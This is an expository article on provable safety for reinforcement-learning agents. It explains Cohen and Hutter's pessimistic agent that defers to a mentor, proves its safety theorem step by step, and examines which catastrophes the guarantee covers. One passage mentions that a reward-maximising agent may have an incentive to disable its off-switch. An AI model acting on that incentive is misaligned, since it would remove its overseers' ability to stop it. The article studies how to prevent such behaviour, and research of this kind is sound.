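# Provable safety for reinforcement-learning agents: what a theorem with a caution parameter can and cannot show

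## Learning agents, irreversible mistakes and the form of the guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from the results of its own actions. It receives a numerical score after each action and gradually learns to favour actions that lead to high scores. The method suits tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as games and simulations. It suits surgery or spacecraft control much less well, because the agent may have to make a fatal mistake to learn that it is fatal. A small body of mathematical work addresses this problem by proving that if the designer sets one number in the agent, a caution parameter, cautiously enough, the agent will probably never cause a given catastrophe. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved such a theorem for an agent that plans for the worst case, with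 few assumptions about its environment.

### The loop between agent and environment

At each time step, an agent chooses an action and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which theorists usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, from the history. A world-model is a hypothesis about the environment that gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the history and the action just taken. Together, a policy and a world-model determine the probability of every possible future, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the world-model's probability for each observation and reward that follows.

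Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often assume the agent's observation reveals the whole hidden state of the environment, which makes the environment a Markov decision process. Cohen and Hutter do not make this assumption, because the same state rarely recurs in a complex environment, and if the environment changes over time, an action that was safe in some state last month may not be safe there today. Their world-models can therefore depend on the entire history.

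An agent that runs for ever could collect an infinite sum of reward under many different policies, and infinite sums are no help in choosing between them. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which shrinks a reward $k$ steps ahead to $\gamma^k$ of its face value. Cohen and Hutter define the value of a policy π in a world-model ν, after the history $h_{<t}$, as

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right]$$

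where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible futures, each weighted by its probability. The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales: a reward of 1 at every step has value 1, and a reward of 0 at every step has value 0. Suppose a policy earns nothing for ten steps and 1 at every step after that. With γ = 0.9 its value is $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35. With γ = 0.99 it is about 0.90, and with γ = 0.999 about 0.99. If the agent is patient enough, a ten-step setback costs next to nothing.

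### Learning by Bayes' rule

The agent does not know which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of world-models, the model class, and gives each of them a prior probability $w(\nu)$, a measure of how credible the model is before any evidence comes in. After each step it revises these numbers by Bayes' rule, and the revised probability of a model is its posterior:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

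Each model's posterior weight is its prior multiplied by the probability it assigned to each observation and reward that occurred, rescaled so that the weights of all the models add up to 1.

For example, an agent might have a lever and two world-models. Under model A, the lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. Under model B, the probability of a 1 is 0.3. The agent's prior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. It pulls the lever once and gets 0, a result that had probability 0.1 under A and 0.7 under B. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.08 for A and 0.14 for B, and dividing by their sum, 0.22, gives posteriors of about 0.36 and 0.64. A second 0 would raise the posterior for B to about 0.92.

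Two properties of the rule matter for safety. First, a model that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because multiplication cannot raise it. Second, the agent learns only from what it has done. If it never uses the lever, and the two models agree about everything else, their probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

### Two doors

Suppose the agent must open one of two doors and can't go back through either. In one possible world, the reward at every later step is 1 behind the left door and 0 behind the right. In the other world, the rewards are swapped. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) called the two destinations "heaven" and "hell" and used this problem to show that no single system can perform well in both worlds.

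Suppose the agent opens the left door with probability $p$. Its expected value is $p$ in the first world and $1-p$ in the second, and the smaller of these is at most one half. Extra computing power doesn't change this, and neither does experience that is the same in both worlds. If the agent first walks for a thousand steps down a corridor that looks the same in both worlds, every factor in Bayes' rule is equal for the two world-models, so the agent reaches the doors with the same probabilities it started with. The first reward behind the door reveals which world the agent is in, but that knowledge comes too late to help if it chose wrongly, because every policy has value 0 behind the wrong door.

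The place behind the wrong door is a trap, a situation from which the lost value can never be recovered. Discounting can distinguish a trap from an ordinary setback. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the agent cares about an ever longer future, and the loss from the ten-step setback shrinks towards zero, while the loss from the wrong door is the full value of 1 at every γ. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses this limit to identify the actions that do not enter traps, which are those that keep the highest attainable value as γ goes to 1.

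Trial and error cannot be safe here, because the only way to learn anything about a door is to open it. The doors are an extreme case of a common problem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent that can learn only by trying actions cannot predict whether an untried one leads to paradise or disaster.

### What the usual guarantees assume

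Theorists mostly judge a learning agent by its regret, which is how much less reward it earns than a reference policy, usually the best policy for the true environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret after $T$ steps can be as large as $T$. A useful guarantee shows that regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step goes to zero. No policy can guarantee this in the example of the two doors. An agent that tosses a coin has an expected regret of $T/2$ in either world, and every other policy does at least as badly in one of them. For this reason, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) classes the general problem as not learnable, meaning that no algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee.

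Many sublinear guarantees nevertheless exist, some of them very strong. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) describes an algorithm whose regret grows only like the logarithm of $T$, with the best possible constant in front. That logarithm only doubles between a thousand steps and a million. The result is possible because the environment is assumed to be "communicating", which means that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time if it follows the right policy. Boone calls the assumption "fairly standard" and cites papers from 2009 to 2025 that share it. The two doors violate it, since no policy leads from hell to heaven.

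Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, let environments depend on the whole history, as Cohen and Hutter do, but still need a similar assumption, which they call recoverability. It compares an agent that follows the best policy from the start with one that follows the worst policy for $t-1$ steps and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the values the two agents can still obtain goes to zero as $t$ grows. In the doors example, the difference is 1 after the first step and stays 1. With a fixed discount factor, the condition is more demanding than it looks. The agent's horizon never lengthens, so recovery would have to keep getting faster, and some environments fail to meet the condition even though every state remains reachable.

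Another way around the problem is to let the agent start again. Episodic learning is divided into separate attempts, called episodes, and the environment returns to its initial state after each one. An agent that opened the wrong door in the first episode opens the other in the second, so its mistake affects only one episode.

A subtler approach leaves the trap in place but changes the scoring. It compares the agent with the best policy *from the agent's current situation* and takes earlier mistakes as given. Hutter himself proposed this for the two doors. The fatal choice then counts as a single wrong decision instead of the loss of all later reward, which he thought fairer because nobody should be blamed much for a choice made with too little information. This seems reasonable as a measure of intelligence but is close to useless as a measure of safety. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues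 (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that an agent in hell counts as a success by this standard, since nothing it could do there would earn more reward.

The altered scoring can even reward recklessness. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best value still attainable. Leike and colleagues concede that this criterion gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all of them, in case one contains hidden treasure. Kosoy similarly remarks that, for sufficiently general classes of environments, algorithms built for sublinear regret in the episodic sense eventually enter every trap they encounter.

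The mathematics is correct, and its assumptions are true for a program that learns a board game, since it can start a new game. They are false in some other applications. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash however well it drives afterwards. It may not be enough to train the system in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, and deploy it only once it has finished learning. Kosoy argues that a simulation may miss some of the intricacies of the physical world, and Plaut and colleagues expect sufficiently general agents to meet new situations after deployment, whatever their training contained.

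If mistakes are permanent and there are no restarts, the agent needs information from a source other than its own trials. It may have outside help or prior knowledge, such as a list of the forbidden actions or one policy that its designers know to be safe. Kosoy argues that the agent needs some prior knowledge of the environment, and that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do. Giving it to the machine is hard because much of it is intuitive and difficult to state formally.

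### A bound on an event

Another weakness of regret as a measure of safety is that it can be the same for an agent that avoids the trap and one that risks it. Suppose the corridor in front of the doors gives a reward of one half at every step and the agent can stay there indefinitely. An agent that never opens a door has a regret of $T/2$ in both worlds. An agent that chooses a door by coin toss and walks through also has an expected regret of $T/2$ in both worlds, even though it enters the trap half the time.

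Cohen and Hutter accept that traps rule out regret bounds in general environments, so they bound the probability of a bad event instead. Theorems with a caution parameter have this general form: *for a given bad event and a tolerated failure probability δ, there is a setting of the caution parameter at which the agent causes the event with probability at most δ, if certain assumptions hold.* In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the parameter is β, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent becomes more cautious as β approaches 1.

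The probability δ covers the agent's whole lifetime, which is a much stronger guarantee than a small risk at each step: an agent with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster per step has about a 63% chance of disaster within a thousand steps. The event and δ are chosen first, so the setting of the caution parameter that suffices may depend on both. The bound also doesn't show that the agent is good at its task. The agent that stays in the corridor for ever satisfies it, and Cohen and Hutter need a separate result to show that their agent also earns reward.

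No parameter setting lets an agent choose safely between the original two doors on its own, because every policy opens the wrong one with probability at least one half in one of the two worlds. The agent needs outside help, which in Cohen and Hutter's design comes from a mentor, a human or trusted policy that can choose an action at the agent's request. The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is in the agent's model class and has positive prior probability. How much protection such a guarantee gives in practice depends on which harms can count as the event, how extreme a parameter setting a given δ requires, whether the assumptions hold in the environment, and what the mentor knows and does.

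## The pessimistic agent and the proof of its safety theorem

Cohen and Hutter's agent learns by Bayes' rule, like the agent with the lever, but it evaluates policies differently. An ordinary Bayesian agent averages a policy's value over all its world-models, weighting each model by its posterior probability. Since values lie between 0 and 1, a model with 5% of the posterior can lower that average by at most 0.05, however disastrous the policy is in that model. The pessimistic agent judges a policy by its lowest value in any of the models it takes into account, so one model with 5% of the posterior can be enough to rule the policy out.

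### Planning for the worst case

At each step the agent ranks its world-models from the most to the least probable. It goes down the list and adds models to a set until their posterior probabilities sum to more than β, then stops. If $\nu^i$ is the model in position $i$, the resulting top set is

$$\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t=\{\nu^1,\dots,\nu^k\},\quad\text{with the smallest } k \text{ for which } \sum_{i=1}^{k} w(\nu^i\mid h_{<t})>\beta.$$

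Because β is below 1, the top set is finite even when the model class is infinite. The agent then looks for the policy whose lowest value in the set is as high as possible:

$$\pi^{\beta}_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

The agent takes only the first action of this policy. At the next step it updates its posterior and recomputes the set and the policy. A larger β adds models to the set, which can lower a policy's worst-case value but never raise it.

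Cohen and Hutter adapted the rule from an optimistic agent that Hutter had designed with Peter Sunehag, which maximises the best case over a finite set of models. Optimism makes an agent explore, because an untried action might bring a high reward, while pessimism discourages exploration.

A small example shows what the choice of β can change. An agent controls a pump that drains a mine, and at each step it runs the pump either slowly or fast. The reward measures the water removed. At high speed the pump also floods a village downstream, but the reward does not register this, and nobody has ever run the pump fast. The agent has four world-models:

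- In the true environment μ, a slow run gives a reward of 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability, so 0.6 on average. A fast run always gives 0.9.
- In a rival model ρ, a slow run gives 0.8 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0.4, so 0.7 on average. A fast run again gives 0.9.
- The model $\mu_E$ is the same as μ until the pump first runs fast. From that step on, the reward is 0 for ever.
- The model $\rho_E$ is the same as ρ with the same change.

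The prior probabilities are 0.60 for μ, 0.20 for ρ, 0.15 for $\mu_E$ and 0.05 for $\rho_E$.

With β = 0.7, the agent puts μ in the set, adds ρ because 0.60 is too little, and stops at 0.80. In both models the best policy is to run the pump fast at every step, which has value 0.9, so the agent floods the village on its first step.

With β = 0.9, a total of 0.80 is not enough, so the agent adds $\mu_E$ and stops at 0.95. Every policy that starts with a fast run now has a worst-case value of 0. Running the pump slowly forever has value 0.6 in μ, 0.7 in ρ and 0.6 in $\mu_E$, so its worst case is 0.6. No policy does better, since any fast run would lower the value in $\mu_E$, so the agent runs the pump slowly.

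The model that protects the village falsely predicts that a fast run would end all reward. In reality the reward would rise to 0.9. The agent has no information about the village, and its designers may never have thought of a flood. The agent avoids fast runs because nothing in its history rules out the false model.

### When the mentor takes over

An agent of this kind rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter let it learn from a mentor. Besides its world-models, the agent has a set of mentor-models, which are policies that the mentor might be following. It gives each one a prior probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule using only the steps at which the mentor chose the action.

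At every step the agent carries out a random test to decide whether to defer:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each with its posterior probability, and computes $X_t$, the value of that mentor-model in that world-model.
2. It computes $Y_t$, the worst-case value of its own best policy.
3. It draws a positive random number $Z_t$, for example uniformly between 0 and 2.
4. If $X_t>Y_t+Z_t$, or if $Y_t=0$, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent does.

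Because the agent compares $X_t$ with $Y_t$, it defers more often when the mentor might earn much more than the agent can count on. Suppose the agent with β = 0.9 is certain that the mentor always runs the pump slowly. Then $Y_t$ is 0.6. At the first step, $X_t$ is 0.6 if the agent draws μ or $\mu_E$, and 0.7 if it draws ρ or $\rho_E$, which has probability 0.25. The agent defers only if $X_t$ is 0.7 and the noise is below 0.1. The noise is that low with probability 0.05, so the overall chance of deferring is 1 in 80.

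The agent with β = 0.7 has a $Y_t$ of 0.9 and never defers to the mentor, who would have kept the village dry. This part of the rule depends on how much reward the mentor might earn, not on safety, so a mentor does not protect an agent whose β is too low.

Safety depends on the case $Y_t=0$, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition. It arises when every policy has value 0 in at least one model of the top set, so no policy has a positive guaranteed value. In the two-door example, this happens if the agent gives each world a probability of one half and β is at least 0.5. The top set then contains both worlds, each door has value 0 in one of them, and the agent leaves the choice to the mentor.

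To stop this from happening forever, Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards the agent receives never fall below some positive number $\varepsilon_r$. The agent can still consider a reward of 0 possible, but it never receives one. As it learns, its top models come to predict the results of its own policy correctly, and the zero condition then arises only finitely often, with probability 1. The proof of safety doesn't use this assumption, the mentor-models or the noise. The mentor-models and the noise affect only how well the agent performs and how often it asks for help.

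### The theorem

An event $E$ is a set of histories that end in an action. It happens at step $t$ if the history up to then, together with the action $a_t$, is in $E$. In the pump example, $E$ contains every history that ends with a fast run. The variable $q_t$ is 1 if the mentor chose the action at step $t$, and $\pi^{\beta}_Z$ is the complete agent, including its deferrals.

Cohen and Hutter's Theorem 11, which they call "Probably Respecting Precedent", has two conditions. The true environment μ must be in the model class, and the class must contain every world-model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory, with a somewhat tighter time limit for a program that checks whether $E$ has just happened. Under these conditions,

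$$\mathrm{P}^{\pi^{\beta}_Z}_{\mu}\Big[\,\text{for all } t:\; E \text{ has not happened before } t \;\Rightarrow\; h_{<t}a_t\notin E \;\text{ or }\; q_t=1\Big]\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

This means that, probably, either $E$ never happens or the mentor, not the agent, takes the action that first causes it. Because "for all $t$" is inside the brackets, one probability covers the agent's whole lifetime. The right-hand side approaches 1 as β approaches 1.

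The constant $c_E$ is positive and depends on the event. It is the ratio $w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$, where $\mu_E$ is the zero-reward copy of the true environment, as in the pump example. The denominator is therefore simply $w(\mu_E)$, and the agent's probability of failure is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

The pump's prior for the copy is 0.15, so the failure probability is at most 6.7% for β = 0.99 and at most 67% for β = 0.9. For β = 0.7 the formula gives 200%, which guarantees nothing. To keep the bound at or below a tolerated δ, the designer must choose a β of at least $1-\delta\,w(\mu_E)$. In a rich model class the copy's prior may be tiny, in which case β must be extremely close to 1.

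Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), states the result for "any given novel event" that the mentor would never cause. The word "given" matters because the β that suffices for one event may be too low for another whose copy has a smaller prior. But the designer doesn't have to describe the event to the agent, because $E$ appears only in the analysis of what the agent will do, not in the agent's definition.

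### A copy of the truth in which reward stops

The proof starts by constructing $\mu_E$, the zero-reward copy of μ. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ gives every observation and reward the same probability as μ. Once $E$ has happened, it gives probability 1 to a reward of 0 at that step and every later one. Its predictions for the observations after that make no difference.

The copy can protect the agent only if it is in the model class, and the proof relies on the limits on computing time to show that it is. A program for $\mu_E$ can run the program for $\mu$ and check at each step whether $E$ has just happened. Suppose that running $\mu$ up to step $t$ takes time $f(t)$ and the check at step $k$ takes at most $g(k)/k$, which does not decrease with $k$. The first $t$ checks then take at most $t\cdot g(t)/t=g(t)$. The total is at most $f(t)+g(t)$, which is within the limits because Cohen and Hutter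 choose them so that the sum of two permitted running times is also permitted. The same holds for memory. So $\mu_E$ is in the class and has a positive prior.

The proof does not use the limits for anything else. Cohen and Hutter point out that the theorem holds for any class that contains, for every event of interest, a zero-reward copy of each of its models.

### The copy's posterior stays in proportion to the truth's

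As long as $E$ has not happened, μ and $\mu_E$ have given the same probability to every observation and reward, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between their posteriors where it started:

$$w(\mu_E\mid h_{<t})=c_E\,w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$$

In the pump example $c_E$ is 0.15/0.60, or one quarter. Suppose the agent with β = 0.9 runs the pump slowly three times and gets a reward of 0.8 each time. In the true environment this has a probability of only 1 in 8, and it makes the rival model look better than it is. The posteriors change as follows:

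| Rewards of 0.8 so far | μ | ρ | $\mu_E$ | $\rho_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 0.343 | 0.114 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.376 | 0.424 | 0.094 | 0.106 |

The true environment becomes less probable relative to its rival, but no more probable relative to its own copy. However long the agent runs the pump slowly, it never gets evidence against the possibility that a fast run would end all reward, so it avoids running the pump fast.

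### How far the truth's posterior can fall

The copy can still drop out of the top set if the truth's posterior falls far enough, because the copy's posterior falls with it. A run of misleading results can cause this, so the proof needs a bound on the probability of such a run.

Let $\mu(x)$ be the true probability that the next observation and reward are $x$. Let $\xi(x)$ be the probability that the agent gives to $x$, which is the average of its models' predictions weighted by their posteriors. If $x$ occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior of μ by $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$. Its inverse therefore changes by the opposite factor:

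$$\frac{1}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t}a_t x)}=\frac{1}{w(\mu\mid h_{<t})}\cdot\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu(x)}$$

The expected value of the inverse posterior at the next step is the sum, over all outcomes $x$ that can actually occur, of $\mu(x)$ times the inverse posterior after $x$. The factors $\mu(x)$ cancel, leaving the current value times a sum of the probabilities $\xi(x)$. This sum is at most 1, so the inverse posterior never rises on average.

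In the pump example, the inverse posterior starts at 1/0.6, or 1.667. After one slow run, it is 1.875 if the reward was 0.8 and 1.458 if the reward was 0.4. Each reward has a true probability of one half, so the expected value after the run is still 1.667.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The classic example is a gambler's wealth in a fair game, and the inverse posterior, multiplied by the prior $w(\mu)$, is the wealth of one such gambler. Suppose a bookmaker knows the true environment $\mu$ and offers fair odds on the next outcome, so that a stake of 1 on $x$ pays $1/\mu(x)$ if $x$ occurs. The gambler starts with 1 and at every step spreads all his money over the possible outcomes in proportion to the agent's probabilities $\xi(x)$. When $x$ occurs, his wealth is multiplied by $\xi(x)/\mu(x)$, and after any history $h_{<t}$ it equals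 $w(\mu)/w(\mu\mid h_{<t})$. For example, if the true environment's posterior has fallen to a tenth of its prior, his wealth is 10.

He is unlikely to do so in a fair game. Suppose he decides to stop as soon as his wealth reaches $c$, and let $p$ be the probability that it ever does. His average wealth is then at least $p\,c$, because he never has less than nothing in the other cases. A fair game can't raise his average above the 1 he started with, so $p$ is at most $1/c$. For the agent, this means that

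$$\mathrm{P}_{\mu}\Big[\,w(\mu\mid h_{<t})\le \frac{w(\mu)}{c}\ \text{ at some time } t\Big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{c}$$

Cohen and Hutter cite this as Doob's martingale inequality. *Proof of the mother theorem* (Ramdas, 2018) traces it to Ville's 1939 work and describes it as an extension of Markov's inequality to an infinite horizon. Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity is large at one chosen time, while Ville's version limits the chance that it is *ever* large, so the safety theorem can cover the agent's whole lifetime. The inequality is also useful in statistics. In *Testing by Betting while Borrowing and Bargaining* (2024), for example, a gambler bets on a coin, and his wealth is a martingale if the coin is fair.

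Cohen and Hutter call the inverse posterior a martingale, which is not quite exact. If some model gives positive probability to an outcome that cannot occur, the $\xi(x)$ of the outcomes that can occur sum to less than 1, and the inverse posterior falls in expectation. The zero-reward copies do this once $E$ has happened, since they predict a reward that the agent never receives. The slip is harmless, because Ramdas's *Proof of Ville's inequality* also covers quantities that fall on average.

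The inequality holds for any policy, so it applies even though the agent's actions depend on its posterior and the mentor sometimes acts in the agent's place.

### While the copy is in the top set

Suppose $E$ has not happened yet and the copy's posterior is greater than $1-\beta$. Then the copy must be in the top set. Without it, the set's total posterior would be at most $1-w(\mu_E\mid h_{<t})$, which is less than $\beta$, so the agent would have kept adding models.

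If a policy's next action would make $E$ happen, all reward in the copy is 0 from that step on, so the policy's value there, and therefore its worst-case value, is 0. If some other policy has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers that one and $E$ does not happen. If no policy has a positive worst-case value, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses the action. The agent does not cause $E$ itself in either case.

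The agent can therefore fail only if the copy's posterior falls to $1-\beta$ or below before $E$ happens. Since the copy's posterior is $c_E$ times the truth's, the truth's posterior must then have fallen to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or below. This is a fall from $w(\mu)$ by a factor of at least

$$c=\frac{c_E\,w(\mu)}{1-\beta},$$

and by Ville's inequality its probability is at most $1/c$, which is the failure probability in the theorem. That completes the proof.

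For the pump with β = 0.9, the truth's posterior would have to fall from 0.6 to 0.4, a factor of 1.5, which has probability at most two thirds. In the table this happens after the third reward of 0.8. ρ and μ then have 0.80 of the posterior together, and the next model on the list, $\rho_E$, has 0.106. Adding it brings the total to 0.906, so the agent stops there and leaves out the copy of the truth.

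The village is still safe, because a fast run also has value 0 in $\rho_E$. This agent never runs the pump fast on its own. Before the first fast run, μ and ρ together always have exactly 0.80 of the posterior, so a top set that covers more than 0.9 must include at least one copy. The theorem guarantees safety only with probability one third here, because the proof follows a single copy and leaves out the protection that the others give.

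### Two corollaries

Cohen and Hutter draw two further conclusions from the theorem. The first, Corollary 12, is titled "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do". Let $E$ be the event that someone takes an action to which the mentor's policy gives probability 0 in that situation, and assume that a program can check this within the time and memory limits. The mentor never causes $E$, by definition, and the agent is probably never the first to cause it. If nobody is the first, $E$ never happens, so the probability that the agent ever takes such an action goes to 0 as β approaches 1.

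The corollary covers only actions that the mentor takes with a probability of exactly zero. It does not exclude an action that the mentor takes once in a million steps, and it does not make the agent behave like the mentor in general. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether a very pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, but they found a counterexample. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and the reward is 1 for heads and one half for tails. Whatever the value of β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half by a fixed margin. An observer who watches for long enough can be practically certain that the agent isn't tossing a fair coin, even though the mentor might have taken any of the same actions.

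A machine that maximises reward may have an incentive to do things nobody wants, such as disabling its off-switch, because they help it collect more reward later. Cohen and Hutter call an event "possibly instrumentally useful" from a given position if, in some later history, a policy takes an action that makes the event happen and still has a positive value at that point. In Corollary 14 they show that, with at least the probability in Theorem 11, an event is not possibly instrumentally useful to the pessimistic agent if it has not yet happened and a program can recognise it within the limits.

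As before, while the zero-reward copy is in the top set, a policy that causes the event has a worst-case value of 0 from that moment on. So if nobody has ever disabled the off-switch, the agent can't expect to gain by disabling it, however much extra reward that would really bring. Cohen and Hutter call this result "fairly trivial" given the theorem, but it adds a claim about what the agent has reason to aim for, which the theorem doesn't cover because it concerns only what the agent does.

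### A later agent that counts all the copies

The pump showed that copies of other models can protect the agent when the copy of the truth has dropped out. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses this fact in a simpler design. The agent maximises ordinary expected value, averaged over all its models. It is pessimistic because the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its models allow rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number set by the designer. An agent that has been receiving high rewards therefore has little to gain from a novel action and, according to its models, could lose a great deal. Whenever its best expected value is $-1$ or less, a mentor chooses the action.

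The agent's prior covers every environment that a computer program can generate, and shorter programs get more weight. For each program that fits the history so far, there is a slightly longer one that gives the same history but a reward of $-L$ for ever once $E$ has happened. Suppose that, right after an action that makes $E$ happen for the first time, these pessimistic versions together have at least a share $s$ of the posterior. No reward exceeds 1, so the expected value at that point is at most

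$$(1-s)\cdot 1+s\cdot(-L)=1-(L+1)\,s.$$

If $s$ is 0.001, an $L$ of 1,999 brings this down to $-1$. The agent acts for itself only when its best available value is above $-1$, so it can't choose the action that causes $E$.

The share $s$ may be small, but bad luck can't wear it away. Evidence against one program shifts weight to others, and these have pessimistic versions of their own. Ebtekar and Cohen can therefore give a guarantee without a failure probability: if

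$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent *never* makes $E$ happen before a mentor does. Here $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and $C$ is a constant that is the same for all events. Each additional bit doubles the $L$ that the guarantee requires.

This condition includes neither the prior nor the posterior of the true environment. Ebtekar and Cohen describe the 2020 bound as looser, since it also depends on the environment's complexity. In that bound, a complex environment with a small prior $w(\mu)$ requires a β closer to 1, even when the event is simple.

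## Catastrophe as an event: which harms the theorem covers

Cohen and Hutter's theorem holds for every event that a program could recognise within certain limits of time and memory. The designer chooses these limits along with the model class, but doesn't have to know which of the events within them are disasters. This matters because a designer with a list of every bad outcome could program the agent to avoid everything on it, but Cohen and Hutter assume that nobody can write such a list for a complex environment.

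### What it takes to recognise an event

An event is a set of histories, so the history must determine whether the event has happened. "Someone ran the pump fast" qualifies, because the last action shows it. "The village flooded" doesn't qualify if the agent has no information about the village, because the same history is then compatible with a flooded village and a dry one. The closest available event is the set of histories that end in an action after which a flood has a probability of, say, at least 1%. Nobody has to write this set down, as long as some program could decide whether a given history belongs to it. The program may contain any facts it needs, such as the height of the village above the river.

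The program must also be fast. If the world-models are allowed time $f(t)$ to produce their first $t$ observations and rewards, the check at step $t$ can take only about $f(t)/t$. Otherwise the zero-reward copy, which repeats the check at every step, might fall outside the model class.

How much this excludes depends on the limits. If the designer allows any running time that is a polynomial in $t$, such as $t^2$ or $t^5$, dividing by $t$ makes no difference, because the result is still a polynomial. If the designer allows only times proportional to $t$, each check must finish in a fixed time, however long the history grows. A program can then detect from the latest action that someone has pressed a forbidden button, but it can't count the presses, because it has no time to read the whole history. The theorem guarantees nothing about events outside the limits, although the agent may still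 avoid them.

### Immediate and delayed harm

The easiest case is a button that releases a toxic gas as soon as someone presses it. The event contains every history that ends with a press. If nobody has pressed the button yet and β is high enough for this event, the agent will probably never be the first to press it.

Suppose the agent can dump waste that reaches the drinking water ten years later, where a sensor detects it. The obvious event, "the sensor has detected waste", happens too late to help. Since an event has to end in an action, this one happens with the first action after the reading, whatever that action is. At that point every policy has value 0 in the zero-reward copy, so the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses the action. The guarantee therefore holds even though the agent has poisoned the water.

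The copy discourages the dumping a little, because it correctly predicts the contamination and then predicts that all reward will stop. But the agent discounts future rewards, and this loss begins ten years away, or 3,650 steps at one step per day. If γ is 0.999, losing all reward from then on reduces the agent's value by at most 0.026. If γ is 0.99, the reduction is practically zero.

A better event is "the agent takes an action that will eventually contaminate the water with probability at least $p$". It happens at the moment of dumping, so the theorem can cover the dumping itself. This is how the theorem can hold, as Cohen and Hutter write, "even for catastrophes we can't recognize immediately". But the new event may be much harder to compute. A chess program detects checkmate almost instantly but may need a very long time to work out whether a move allows a forced mate forty moves later.

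To recognise the dumping as harmful, a program has to forecast ten years ahead from the history. An exact forecast adds up the probabilities of all possible futures, and even with only two possible outcomes per step, there are about $10^{30}$ futures after 100 steps. With a fixed horizon, this number is a constant, and limits that ignore constant factors can allow for it. Without a horizon, there may be no program that always finds the answer. The forecast also depends on what the agent does in the meantime, so the program might have to simulate the agent, whose computations Cohen and Hutter describe as intractable. The event that would protect the water may therefore fall outside the limits, even though contaminated water is easy to recognise.

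### One accident as a precedent

The guarantee for an event ends once the event has happened, and it does not stop the mentor from causing the event. Suppose the mentor in the pump example runs the pump fast once by mistake. The village floods and the reward is 0.9. Both zero-reward copies gave that reward a probability of 0, so their posteriors fall to 0. Only μ and ρ remain, and in both a fast run always earns 0.9, so the agent runs the pump fast at every step from then on.

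A richer model class could prevent this, because "someone runs the pump fast for the second time" is also an event, and nobody has caused it yet. The zero-reward copy for that event matches the true environment throughout the first flood and predicts no further reward only after the second. The third fast run, the fourth and so on give similar events, but the priors of all their copies add up to at most 1. Those priors must therefore shrink towards 0, so any fixed β gives a useful guarantee for only finitely many of the events.

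An event counts as a precedent only if it happened during the agent's own history. A flood is unprecedented if none has happened since the agent started running, even if rivers flooded villages long before that.

### Small steps that add up

An event can depend on the whole history, so a series of familiar actions can lead to an unprecedented event. Suppose every slow run of the pump lowers the water table slightly, and the wells dry up after 10,000 runs. A safeguard that only compared each action with earlier ones would miss the danger, because slow runs are familiar. But a program can recognise the event "someone runs the pump for the ten-thousandth time" by counting. If β is high enough for that event, the agent will probably stop at 9,999 runs or leave the next one to the mentor.

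The theorem covers the action that causes a catastrophe, but not earlier actions that may make it unavoidable. For example, a car that enters a bend too fast may reach a point where every action leads to a crash. The zero condition then applies and the mentor takes control. The car still crashes, but the guarantee holds because the mentor chose the last action.

Events defined by a probability have a similar gap. Suppose the event is "the agent takes an action with at least a 1% chance of causing a disaster". A hundred actions that each carry an independent 0.9% risk never trigger this event, but together they have about a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Defining the event by accumulated risk would close the gap, if a program could compute that risk within the limits.

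### Harm the agent could have prevented

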